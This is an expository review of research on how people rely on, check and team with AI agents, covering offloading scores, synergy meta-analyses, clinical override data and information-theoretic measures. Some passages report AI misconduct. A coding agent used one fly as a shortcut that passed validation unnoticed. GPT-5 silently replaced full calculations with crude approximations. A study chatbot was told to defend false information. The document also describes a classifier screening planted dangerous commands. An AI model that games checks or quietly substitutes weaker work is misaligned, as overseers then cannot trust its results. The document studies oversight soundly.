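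Counts of permission rules have also changed meaning. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but they stay in the user's settings file and apply again when she leaves auto mode. A user who allowed every Python program in June may therefore have more protection now, even though her settings file hasn't changed.

The change also helps researchers study the effect of the approval setting, because it altered people's settings without their asking. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but those users had chosen it and may have been more productive anyway. Comparing people who joined just before and just after 14 August would largely avoid this problem. If the later group interrupted in 9% of turns from the start, the rise that Anthropic found in February was probably due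 to the approval setting rather than experience. Researchers could use enterprise users who kept the old default for longer to check whether a new model or product change had altered behaviour at the same time.

### How much of the work did the AI do?

Approvals and interruptions also miss the size of what a person hands over. A developer who asks for a complete refund page and one who asks for the name of a function have each sent one message. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure the difference from recordings of clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Language models divide the recording into steps and identify those in which an AI helped. For each of these, a model then writes out the steps that an average person would have needed without AI. If the recorded work took *n* steps and the version without AI would have taken *m*,

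offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose the shop's developer makes a repair in 40 steps. She uses AI help for six of them, and each of those six would have taken five steps by hand. Without AI, the repair would have taken 34 + 30 = 64 steps. She saved 24 steps, so her score is 24/64, or 0.375.

To test the score, the researchers had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are rushed, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The abstract gives the difference as 43%, but the printed averages work out to 46%. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly more often, in 25.6% of labelled interactions compared with 11.9%.

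Ratings of mental load hardly differed (3.63 and 3.56). This is limited evidence against self-reports, because mental load isn't reliance. A person in a hurry may feel just as strained even when the AI does more of the work. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) gives another reason to doubt what people report about working with AI. It found that AI always reduced effort but didn't always save time, and that tasks felt shorter because they took less effort.

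The two groups of developers also differed on a much simpler measure, the share of steps that AI helped with. It was 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). Padmakumar and colleagues don't compare their score with this share, so it is unclear how much the simulated steps add. The two groups had almost the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18 on average. The averages imply that the model estimated each one to replace roughly eight human steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group, so most of the difference in scores depends on those estimates. People judged over 85% of a sample of the simulated steps plausible, but the steps describe an average user, so an expert and a beginner who hand over the same job get the same score.

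A high offloading score doesn't by itself show over-reliance. The researchers suggest setting a limit at the point where people no longer understand their own code, which they tested with ten questions afterwards. Across all 40 participants, the correlation between the score and understanding was only −0.145, too weak to distinguish from zero with a sample that size. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code, but removing people who don't fit a trend nearly always strengthens it. Those 11 also show why a single limit wouldn't work, since five of them had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build and had apparently learned from it.

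### Signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard logs

Researchers who know which outputs are wrong can look for behaviour that tends to accompany mistakes. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and defend it if challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Software grouped similar stretches of this activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups in which people had kept unusually many or few of the errors.

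In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute without editing. Those who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times and often revised the pasted text. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot switched back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

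Counting every question as a check would be misleading. Nine people paused, typed a follow-up question challenging the chatbot's ranking, and then accepted the ranking. "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me," one said. They noticed that something might be wrong but asked the chatbot that had made the error. An agent's log would show the same pauses and questions if a developer asked the agent whether its repair was correct and then accepted its answer without checking.

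Liu and colleagues don't claim that these signs can identify over-reliance in an individual, and they had too little data to build a predictive model. Each task also had a 15-minute limit, which encourages copying. Pasting an answer unread leaves errors in the work only if the answer contains them, so with an accurate chatbot the same behavior would count as appropriate reliance by the outcome standard. These signs are better evidence of how little someone checked than of whether they should have checked more.

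### Supervision that leaves no trace in the log

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) watched how scientists in a computational biology laboratory examine the work of coding agents. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code can do routine research tasks in a scientifically acceptable way.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the allowed margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A log of approvals and interruptions would have looked the same if the agent had done the task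 correctly.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The lead researcher in the laboratory used quicker checks. When an agent analysed how a fly walks, he plotted the positions of its left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. This check takes a few seconds and happens outside the agent's interface, so a usage log could show no checking at all. It can also miss errors, because a plot can look plausible even when the agent has attached every label one video frame too early or too late.

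People also supervise an agent before it starts, by limiting which files it can reach or spelling out the method it should follow. The laboratory team debated how much of this to do. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to fill in the method itself and could get it wrong, but writing a very detailed prompt meant doing much of the scientific thinking for the agent. In Anthropic's measures, a developer who spends half an hour writing instructions and then lets the agent run uninterrupted looks the same as one who types a single line and walks away.

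## Does the pair do better than its stronger member?

A person who supervises an agent improves the result only if the two together do better than the agent would have done alone. To test this, researchers compare the results of the human-agent pair with what the person and the agent each achieve separately.

### Augmentation and synergy

A pair shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than either member alone. In the invented example of 200 bug reports, the developer got 130 right on her own, the AI got 150, and the developer with the AI's advice got 162. The pair beat her by 32 and the AI by 12, so it showed both.

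Suppose she had rejected correct advice in 35 of the 60 cases where she needed it, instead of 18. She would have got 145 cases right, or 72.5%. An experiment that compared only people alone with people using the AI would show a clear improvement from 65%, but it wouldn't show that the AI alone would have got 75%. Such an experiment can't show synergy, however large the improvement, because it doesn't measure how well the AI does without the person.

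Augmentation can still be the right thing to measure. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation. But where the AI could do the job alone, a pair that performs worse than the AI is hard to justify on performance.

### How reliance errors decide the result

If the developer never changes an answer on which she and the AI agree, only their disagreements matter:

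pair − AI alone = wrong advice resisted − right advice rejected = 30 − 18 = 12

pair − person alone = right advice accepted − wrong advice accepted = 42 − 10 = 32

The pair does worse than the AI alone if the person overrides more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones, which is a result of under-reliance. It does worse than the person alone if she abandons more right answers than wrong ones because of the AI, which is a result of over-reliance.

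Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that a pair achieves synergy if and only if both differences are positive. They call the first condition Human Correction and the second Algorithmic Correction. If the AI is the stronger member, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. In the version where the developer rejected right advice 35 times, she resisted wrong advice only 30 times, so Human Correction fails and the pair gets five fewer answers right than the AI.

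People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. In the quiz tournament, teams occasionally reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. The general version of the theorem adds such cases to both differences and subtracts the cases in which the person and the AI were both right but the final answer was wrong.

Human Correction gets harder to meet as the AI improves, so good reliance scores don't guarantee synergy. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, and the developer accepts 80% of its right advice and resists 80% of its wrong advice. Her RAIR and RSR are both 0.80, better than in the original example. But she rejects 18 right answers and resists only 8 wrong ones, so the pair gets 10 fewer right than the AI would alone.

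### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers combine results from different tasks.

The pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average. The table compares them with the better of the two members.

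| Experiments | Pair minus its better member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. The baseline is slightly too high, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever member was lucky. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

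In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. How the pair performed relative to its better member differed significantly between the two types of task, but the 34 effect sizes for creation tasks are too few to establish that those pairs beat their better member. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can contribute different things to creation tasks, because some parts need human insight and others are routine enough for an AI to fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance.

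Work with a coding agent resembles a creation task in this respect, but the developer still has to decide whether to accept the repair.

The largest difference depended on who was better alone. One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

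Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result doesn't seem to come from having more room for improvement. If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews, about 15 points above the stronger member, and on 95% of the bird images, about 14 points above. The pair gained more than half of those possible points on the bird images but did worse than its stronger member on the reviews.

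### Newer AI, same shortfall

These experiments predate current agents, and most of them didn't use generative AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of 26 October 2026, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but worse than their better member by 0.35.

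The result is strikingly similar to the earlier one, given that the two sets of studies hardly overlap. But only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the other 397 can't be used to measure synergy. Without eight outliers, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. The update also covers generative AI in general, so it doesn't establish how well people do with agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

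Pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work, relative to both the person alone and the stronger member (p = 0.031 for the latter). This fits the earlier explanation for creation tasks. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for new experiments. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers. A second AI model checked 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and disagreed where it couldn't get the full text.

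Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

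Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the pair beat its better member by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, compared with a shortfall of 0.17 without feedback, though neither figure differs reliably from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Only the negative figure is well established, because the positive one rests on 24 effect sizes. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues can't tell whether feedback caused the difference. Explanations could plausibly help more, though, once people have seen some of them turn out to be wrong.

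### Doctors who overrode the AI too often

Campagner and colleagues can show which reliance error lowered pairs' scores, because they have counts of first answers, AI answers and final answers from seven clinical studies. A meta-analysis of average scores can't separate the two errors. The last two columns give the numbers that determine Human Correction.

| Diagnosis | Doctor alone | AI alone | Pair | Wrong advice resisted | Right advice rejected |
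|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The pair beat both members in the last three studies, where the doctors were at least slightly better than the AI. In the first four, the AI was better and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

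Their own counts suggest instead that the pairs fell short through under-reliance. In the four studies without synergy, doctors whose first diagnosis was right gave in to wrong advice in only 169 of 1,188 cases, or 14%. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they rejected the AI's in 1,339 of 2,016 cases, or 66%. A warning against trusting the AI too much would probably have made the pairs do worse.

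The design may have encouraged this, because all the doctors committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In five of the seven studies the AI was also simulated, so the doctors had never used it in their own practice. The most impressive result, for spinal X-rays, is based on 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists.

The colitis study shows that a pair can achieve synergy without good reliance. The doctors rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times, yet the pair did 1.6 points better than the doctors alone. More than half of that gain came from cases where the doctor and the AI had both been wrong and the doctor then changed to the correct answer. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer made the doctors reconsider the case.

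### What would a human reviewer add to a classifier?

In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, a classifier and human testers each checked an agent's commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 143, only 6 of which the classifier had missed. If a command could run only when both allowed it, the pair would stop 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

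For the testers, this would be a large augmentation, from 13.6% to 89.6%. A study that compared people with and without the classifier could present the gain as successful teamwork, although nearly all of it would come from the classifier.

Even the gain of six is weak evidence of teamwork. When either reviewer can stop a command, a second reviewer can only add refusals, so the pair can't catch fewer dangerous commands than its better member. But the second review takes time and adds needless refusals. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each additional catch.

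The testers added so little partly because they caught few commands overall, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. A reviewer who also refused only 143 commands, but whose refusals included 60 of those 116, would raise the total to 94.7%. A company choosing a reviewer therefore needs to know which dangerous commands she catches, because her overall catch rate doesn't show how many of them the classifier would miss.

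If the person can overrule the classifier, she can also make the result worse. Approving six of the 937 commands it rightly blocked would cancel out her six catches, and approving a seventh would make the pair do worse than the classifier alone.

Nobody has tested either arrangement. The 89.6% comes from combining decisions that the testers and the classifier made separately. A tester who knew a classifier was also checking might read less carefully, as people in the flight simulator did with reliable automation. But a warning from the classifier might make her recheck a command she would otherwise have approved.

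### Being good with an AI

Group averages also hide differences between people. Two developers who do equally well alone may get very different results with the same agent, and their raw scores with it don't show whether one uses it better or had easier questions.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, deal with this by using item response theory, a method that exam designers use to score people on questions of unequal difficulty. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest version,

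chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. Someone whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

Suppose the developer's ability is 0 alone and 1.5 with the AI (invented numbers). On an easy question with a difficulty of −1, her chance of answering correctly rises from 73% to 92%. On a hard one with a difficulty of 1, it rises from 27% to 62%. The gain in percentage points is nearly twice as large on the hard question, although her abilities are the same for both. A researcher who ignored difficulty could conclude that a developer was especially good at using AI when she had only been given harder questions.

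The data came from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. People with high ability still did best overall, but people with lower ability gained most. Solving problems alone and solving them with an AI were also distinct abilities. A model that included both made better predictions than one that didn't, by about five times the standard error. A company's best programmers may therefore not be the best people to supervise its agents.

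The gains of 29 and 23 points are over people working alone, so in the terms used here they show augmentation, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) adds evidence that people did more than copy the AI's answers. People improved even on problems that the AI couldn't solve by itself, and those who gained most on these problems also tended to gain most on the others (a correlation of 0.80).

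This still doesn't show that the pairs beat the AI overall, because a pair can hardly do worse than the AI on problems selected because the AI fails them. To establish synergy across all the problems, researchers would also have to count how often people caused the pair to get a problem wrong that the AI would have got right alone.

*Theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and thinks, seemed to make people better at working with an AI. A developer with this skill might realise that the agent has never seen the shop's refund policy, and include it in her request. People with better theory of mind did better with the AI, but not when working alone. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with how well the same person took its perspective from moment to moment, so stable differences between people, such as education, are less likely to explain the whole effect.

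Riedl and Rosas also report that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the AI. The estimate is close to zero (−0.07), but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the AI could have helped or harmed them. The correlation also doesn't show that teaching people to think about what an AI knows would make them better at using it.

### Scientists and agents as one system

Reasoning problems have known answers, but a research project may run for months before anyone can say whether it succeeded. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should nevertheless study scientists and their AI agents together, as a single human-agent system. With most of the agents they review, the scientist sets a goal at the start and judges the work afterwards.

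They propose a simple measure of what the collaboration is worth:

utility = collaboration advantage − collaboration disadvantage

The advantage is the team's performance compared with that of its best member, the same comparison that defines synergy. The disadvantage is the burden of working together, including messages and mental effort. In the bug-report example, the developer and the AI got 12 more reports right than the AI alone. If she spent a minute on each of the 200 reports, each extra right answer took nearly 17 minutes of her time, which may or may not be worthwhile.

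Interruptions can lower an agent's performance as well. In a small experiment with ten research tasks, an agent that never asked questions scored 0.39. When the researchers encouraged it to ask, it asked once and scored 0.36. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 times and scored 0.24. But the agent received only an automatic message to continue, not answers from a scientist, so the experiment doesn't show whether real help would have made up for the interruptions.

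Emami and colleagues use published accounts of scientists at work to describe the possible benefits. In one, a complexity theorist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem they had never had time to publish. The model planned and drafted the paper, while the theorist noticed that earlier work was missing and corrected a false assumption in one of the proofs. In another, a physicist used GPT-5 to build a simplified model of how thermonuclear burn spreads. GPT-5 drafted the equations and the simulation, but the physicist had to tune the physical conditions and reject crude approximations that GPT-5 had silently substituted for full calculations.

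In both accounts, an expert caught errors that would have spoiled the work, which is an example of Human Correction. The accounts are weaker evidence of synergy, because nobody measured what the expert or the model would have produced alone in the same time. They are also published successes, and an expert who spent a week on a plausible but false proof would be less likely to write about it.

Emami and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such comparisons may not be worth the resources they require. They suggest starting with surveys, agent logs and substitutes that require fewer resources, such as measuring how much a scientist edits the agent's draft, and running full comparisons only when these look promising. They also suggest having a stronger language model play the scientist. This could test whether an agent uses advice well, but not whether a real scientist would notice the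 agent's mistakes.

They also mention a stricter baseline, which compares the mixed pair with two people working together or two agents working together, whichever pair does better. A second reviewer helps whether it is a person or an agent, so a developer and an agent might beat either one alone and still do no better than two agents that check each other's repairs.

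## When is joint behaviour an emergent property of the pair?

Suppose two of the shop's developers use the same two coding agents. One checks nearly every repair by agent A and few by agent B, while the other mostly checks agent B's. How often repairs get checked then depends on the combination of developer and agent, not on either alone. Tests of synergy wouldn't reveal this, because they compare how many repairs come out right rather than how the developers behave.

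A pattern of delegating and checking belongs to the pair if nobody could predict it from studying the person and the agent separately. The source of the pattern affects what a company can do about over-reliance. If it comes from the person, the company can train that person, and if it comes from the agent, the company can change the agent. If it comes from the pair, the company has to test the combinations it plans to use, because testing the person and the agent separately won't reveal the pattern.

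### Information found only in the two together

Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries *synergistic information* about an outcome that matters for the task. Their method, partial information decomposition, starts from *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose a developer accepts exactly half of all repairs. A repair's length gives one bit about her decision if she always accepts short repairs and rejects long ones, and 0 bits if length makes no difference to her.

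When two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about an outcome Y, the method sorts that information into four parts. Some is *unique* to the first source and some to the second. *Redundant* information is available from either source alone, and *synergistic* information only from both together.

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

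Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. They therefore need another rule, and a common choice is the minimum rule for redundancy:

redundant = the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y)

The reasoning is that two sources can't share more information than the less informative one contains.

### A user who guesses

In this invented example, an agent gets half its repairs right, and a user accepts half of them by tossing a coin. Her reliance counts as appropriate when she accepts a right repair or rejects a wrong one. Someone who knows only that a repair was right can't tell whether she relied on the agent appropriately, because she may have rejected it, and knowing only that she accepted it doesn't help either. Each fact alone gives 0 bits about whether her reliance was appropriate, but both together give 1 bit. Redundancy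 is zero by the minimum rule, so the whole bit is synergistic.

The table compares her with three other users of the same agent. The 80% user makes the right call equally often on good and bad repairs.

| User | Appropriate decisions | Bits from the agent's correctness alone | Bits from the user's acceptance alone | Synergistic bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts everything | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
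| Judges correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Always judges correctly | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these four users accept half of the repairs, but one of them is guessing and another never makes a mistake. The agent's record is the same for all four. Nobody could therefore identify over-reliance from either party's record alone.

High synergistic information also doesn't mean that the pair works well. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the user guesses, and zero when the user is perfect, because a perfect user's decisions are always appropriate and leave no uncertainty to resolve. The guesser tosses coins without responding to the agent, so the synergy comes only from defining appropriate reliance as a match between the user's decision and the agent's correctness. Synergistic information may be necessary for emergence, but finding some of it doesn't show that the pair has developed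 any behaviour of its own.

### The pair's past and its future

Another test that Riedl and Rosas describe looks at change over time. It asks whether a measure of the whole pair predicts its own future better than the two members' separate states do. For a user and an agent, the score is

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − I(user now; V later) − I(agent now; V later)

V could be whether the user's latest decision was appropriate. Suppose V gives 0.5 bits of information about whether the user's next decision will be appropriate, while the user's current behaviour gives 0.1 bits and the agent's gives 0.15. The score is then 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.25, and a positive score indicates synergy.

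A negative score is inconclusive because the formula subtracts redundant information twice. If the user's and the agent's states each gave the same 0.3 bits and the score were −0.1, at least 0.2 bits would still be available only from the two together.

A positive score can also mislead. If the developer's repairs come in easy and hard batches, one appropriate decision will tend to follow another just because the batch is easy. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing the score with scores from shuffled data, but shuffling doesn't remove the influence of a shared cause that nobody recorded.

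Riedl tried the test on groups of ten language models. Each model proposed a number without seeing the others' proposals, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The group learned only whether its total was too high or too low. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their combination did. This result agrees with the coin-tossing example, though the study tested groups of models, not people supervising agents.

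### Why one agent isn't enough

For human-AI pairs, Riedl and Rosas argue by elimination, mainly from Riedl and Weidmann's experiment with reasoning problems. On hard problems that the AI fails alone, knowing how either member does alone gives almost no information about the joint result, so little of the information about that result can be unique to one member or redundant between them. People still improved on these problems, so the remaining information must be synergistic. This would count as synergy even if the AI only reminded people of something they already knew, because that knowledge surfaced only when both were present.

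The argument treats the AI's contribution only as right or wrong, but a wrong answer can come with an explanation that contains the missing step. Someone who copies that step is using information the AI supplied, yet the analysis would classify the result as synergistic.

The gains also seemed to come from a stable ability of each person, and letting that ability vary with problem difficulty didn't improve predictions. A researcher might therefore predict a person's results with a new agent from her results with the last one. Those results would still be synergistic by Riedl and Rosas's criterion, but they would reflect her own ability rather than an emergent property of the pair.

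"Studied separately" can mean studying the person without any AI or studying her with other agents. Only the second makes much sense for checking, because she can't check an agent that isn't there. A personality questionnaire is a poor substitute. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier work in which people's general propensity to trust didn't predict their reliance on AI. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that an experiment with a single AI partner can't identify an effect of the pairing.

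### Swapping partners

A crossed design solves this by having each user work with several agents and each agent with several users. Researchers assign the pairings at random, keep the tasks comparable, and split the checking rate into parts:

checking rate = overall average + user effect + agent effect + pairing effect + chance

Suppose the two developers check these shares of repairs (the numbers are invented).

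| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Second developer | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The first developer checks 10 percentage points more than average, and agent A's repairs are checked 10 points more than average, so a researcher would expect her to check 70% of agent A's repairs. She checks 90%, so the pairing effect is 20 points. The pairing effect is the same size in the other three cells, so the pairings account for two-thirds of the variance, and the users and the agents account for a sixth each.

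If each figure comes from only ten repairs, chance alone could shift it by 10 to 15 points, which can easily look like a pairing effect. Each pair therefore has to work together on many tasks, preferably in several sessions, so that one bad session isn't mistaken for a feature of the pair.

For single decisions to check or not, researchers can use the kind of model that *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) applies to differences between software projects. The model uses the log-odds of checking and sets the variance due to chance at π²/3, or about 3.29. If the user and agent variances were 0.5 each and the pairing variance were 2, the pairing would account for 2 ÷ 6.29, or 32%, of the total variance. A field study would also need a term for the project, because developers' projects differ.

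Several published studies use part of this design, but none of those described here separates checking into the three effects. Gor and colleagues come closest, with nine quiz teams that picked new AI teammates before every round. But the 24 matches provide only 96 placements of an agent with a team, for up to 144 possible combinations, so few pairings could recur. The lowest-scoring team also picked first, so if a weak team was more willing to leave an agent unmuted, that might simply be because it had first choice. How often teams muted their agents also varied with the theme of the round, from 30% to 100%.

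In two studies, the same people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with several partners. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), the convention gap was higher with one type of AI than with another for all 22 people who had played at least three games with each. When everyone shifts in the same direction, the agent accounts for much of the difference. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. They rated each partner only once, after both rounds, so the ratings can't separate a pairing effect from chance.

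Even with the right data, a study can miss an effect of the pairing if its analysis leaves the pairing out. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which isn't about reliance, crosses participants, models and questions in 29,140 combinations. Its main statistical model has no term for the pairing of participant and model, so any effect of that pairing becomes part of the unexplained variation.

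The best evidence that pairings matter comes from an experiment on work quality. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, randomly paired 1,258 people with agents prompted to be high or low on each of five personality traits. The pairs had 40 minutes to make display ads for a think tank. The agent could edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. Other people then rated the 7,266 ads.

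Some combinations did worse than you would expect from each personality separately. Quality was 0.39 standard deviations lower when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, and 0.29 lower when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one. In the chat logs of the pairings with the largest effects, the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more. This could lead to over-reliance, but the researchers didn't measure whether people checked the agent's work. No pairing had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork.

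Each person in Ju and Aral's study had only one agent, so the study could detect only pairing effects that follow from the measured personality traits. If two equally extraverted people react differently to the same agent for some other reason, the difference counts as chance in the analysis.

### How a group can stop checking

A crossed design shows where a pattern lies but not how it arose. Biswas's simulation, from August 2026, models that process in 400 users who each face 100 tasks. On every task, a user solves the problem alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. In simplified form, the three options are worth

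alone = chance of being right alone − effort

accept = trust − cost of using the AI + s × share of peers who last accepted unchecked

check = expected score after checking − cost of using the AI − cost of checking

Trust is the score the user expects from the AI's answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a partly right one. The factor s is the strength of peer influence. Users tend to pick the most valuable option. An option worth 0.1 more than another is e^(10 × 0.1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

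These rules create two feedback loops. The first is within each user. Her trust affects whether she checks the AI's answers, which affects what she learns about the AI and therefore her later trust. The second is between users. If s is 0.3 and half of a user's peers accept answers unchecked, doing the same becomes worth 0.15 more to her, which multiplies the odds of her choosing it over either alternative by 4.5. Her own unchecked use then influences her peers.

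Without peer influence, over-reliance depended mainly on the AI's quality and the tasks' difficulty. Biswas's over-reliance score ranged from 0.03 with a good AI and easy tasks to 0.28 with a poor AI and hard tasks. When users learned from one another's results, their trust became more alike, but average over-reliance hardly changed. The average rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 only when seeing peers skip checks made skipping more attractive.

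Biswas then tried three remedies with a poor AI and hard tasks, and compared their effects on checking and on regret (the payoff users lose by not choosing the best option).

| Change to the simulation | Decisions with a check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Peer influence is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Users also see peers checking | 100% | 0.07 |

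Making checks visible looks far better than making them take less effort, but the comparison isn't fair. The simulation gives visible checking a strength of 1.0, compared with 0.3 for visible unchecked use. A simulated user therefore gains as much from seeing all her peers check as from getting a right answer instead of a wrong one. With weaker settings, checking recovered only partly.

Biswas didn't fit the model to data, and checked only that it reproduces three broad patterns: people trust a poor AI less once checking has exposed its errors, they trust a good AI more with experience, and unchecked use spreads through a group. The third follows almost directly from the model's rule about peers. The figures are therefore hypotheses about which remedies might help, not forecasts of how much they would help.

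The simulation is also more about groups than pairs. Its AI never changes in response to a user, so the two can't develop habits together. Populations that started with low trust ended up checking as often as those that started with high trust, so someone who knew the rules, the AI and the tasks could predict where a population would settle without knowing how it started.

Real pairs may depend more on their history. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that an agent with memory changes its behaviour in response to its user. After three months, the developer's requests have helped shape her agent, and her colleague's copy may behave differently. A crossed design that treats both copies as one agent would count this difference as a pairing effect. Researchers could test for the memory's influence by replacing it with a blank one, with her prior consent but without telling her when.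 If her checking changed, some of the pattern depended on what the agent had stored.

### Disputes over definitions and data

How much synergy researchers find depends on how they define redundancy. Suppose a repair goes live only if the developer and an automated test both approve it, and each independently approves half of all repairs. The two decisions together give 0.81 bits about whether a repair goes live, and each alone gives 0.31. Under the minimum rule, redundancy is 0.31 bits and synergy is 0.50. Riedl and Rosas analyse the same logical structure with a different definition, which counts as synergy only what an observer could learn about the outcome from a signal that reveals nothing about either decision alone. Synergy is then 0.31 bits.

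The equations also show which way the minimum rule leans:

synergistic = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundant

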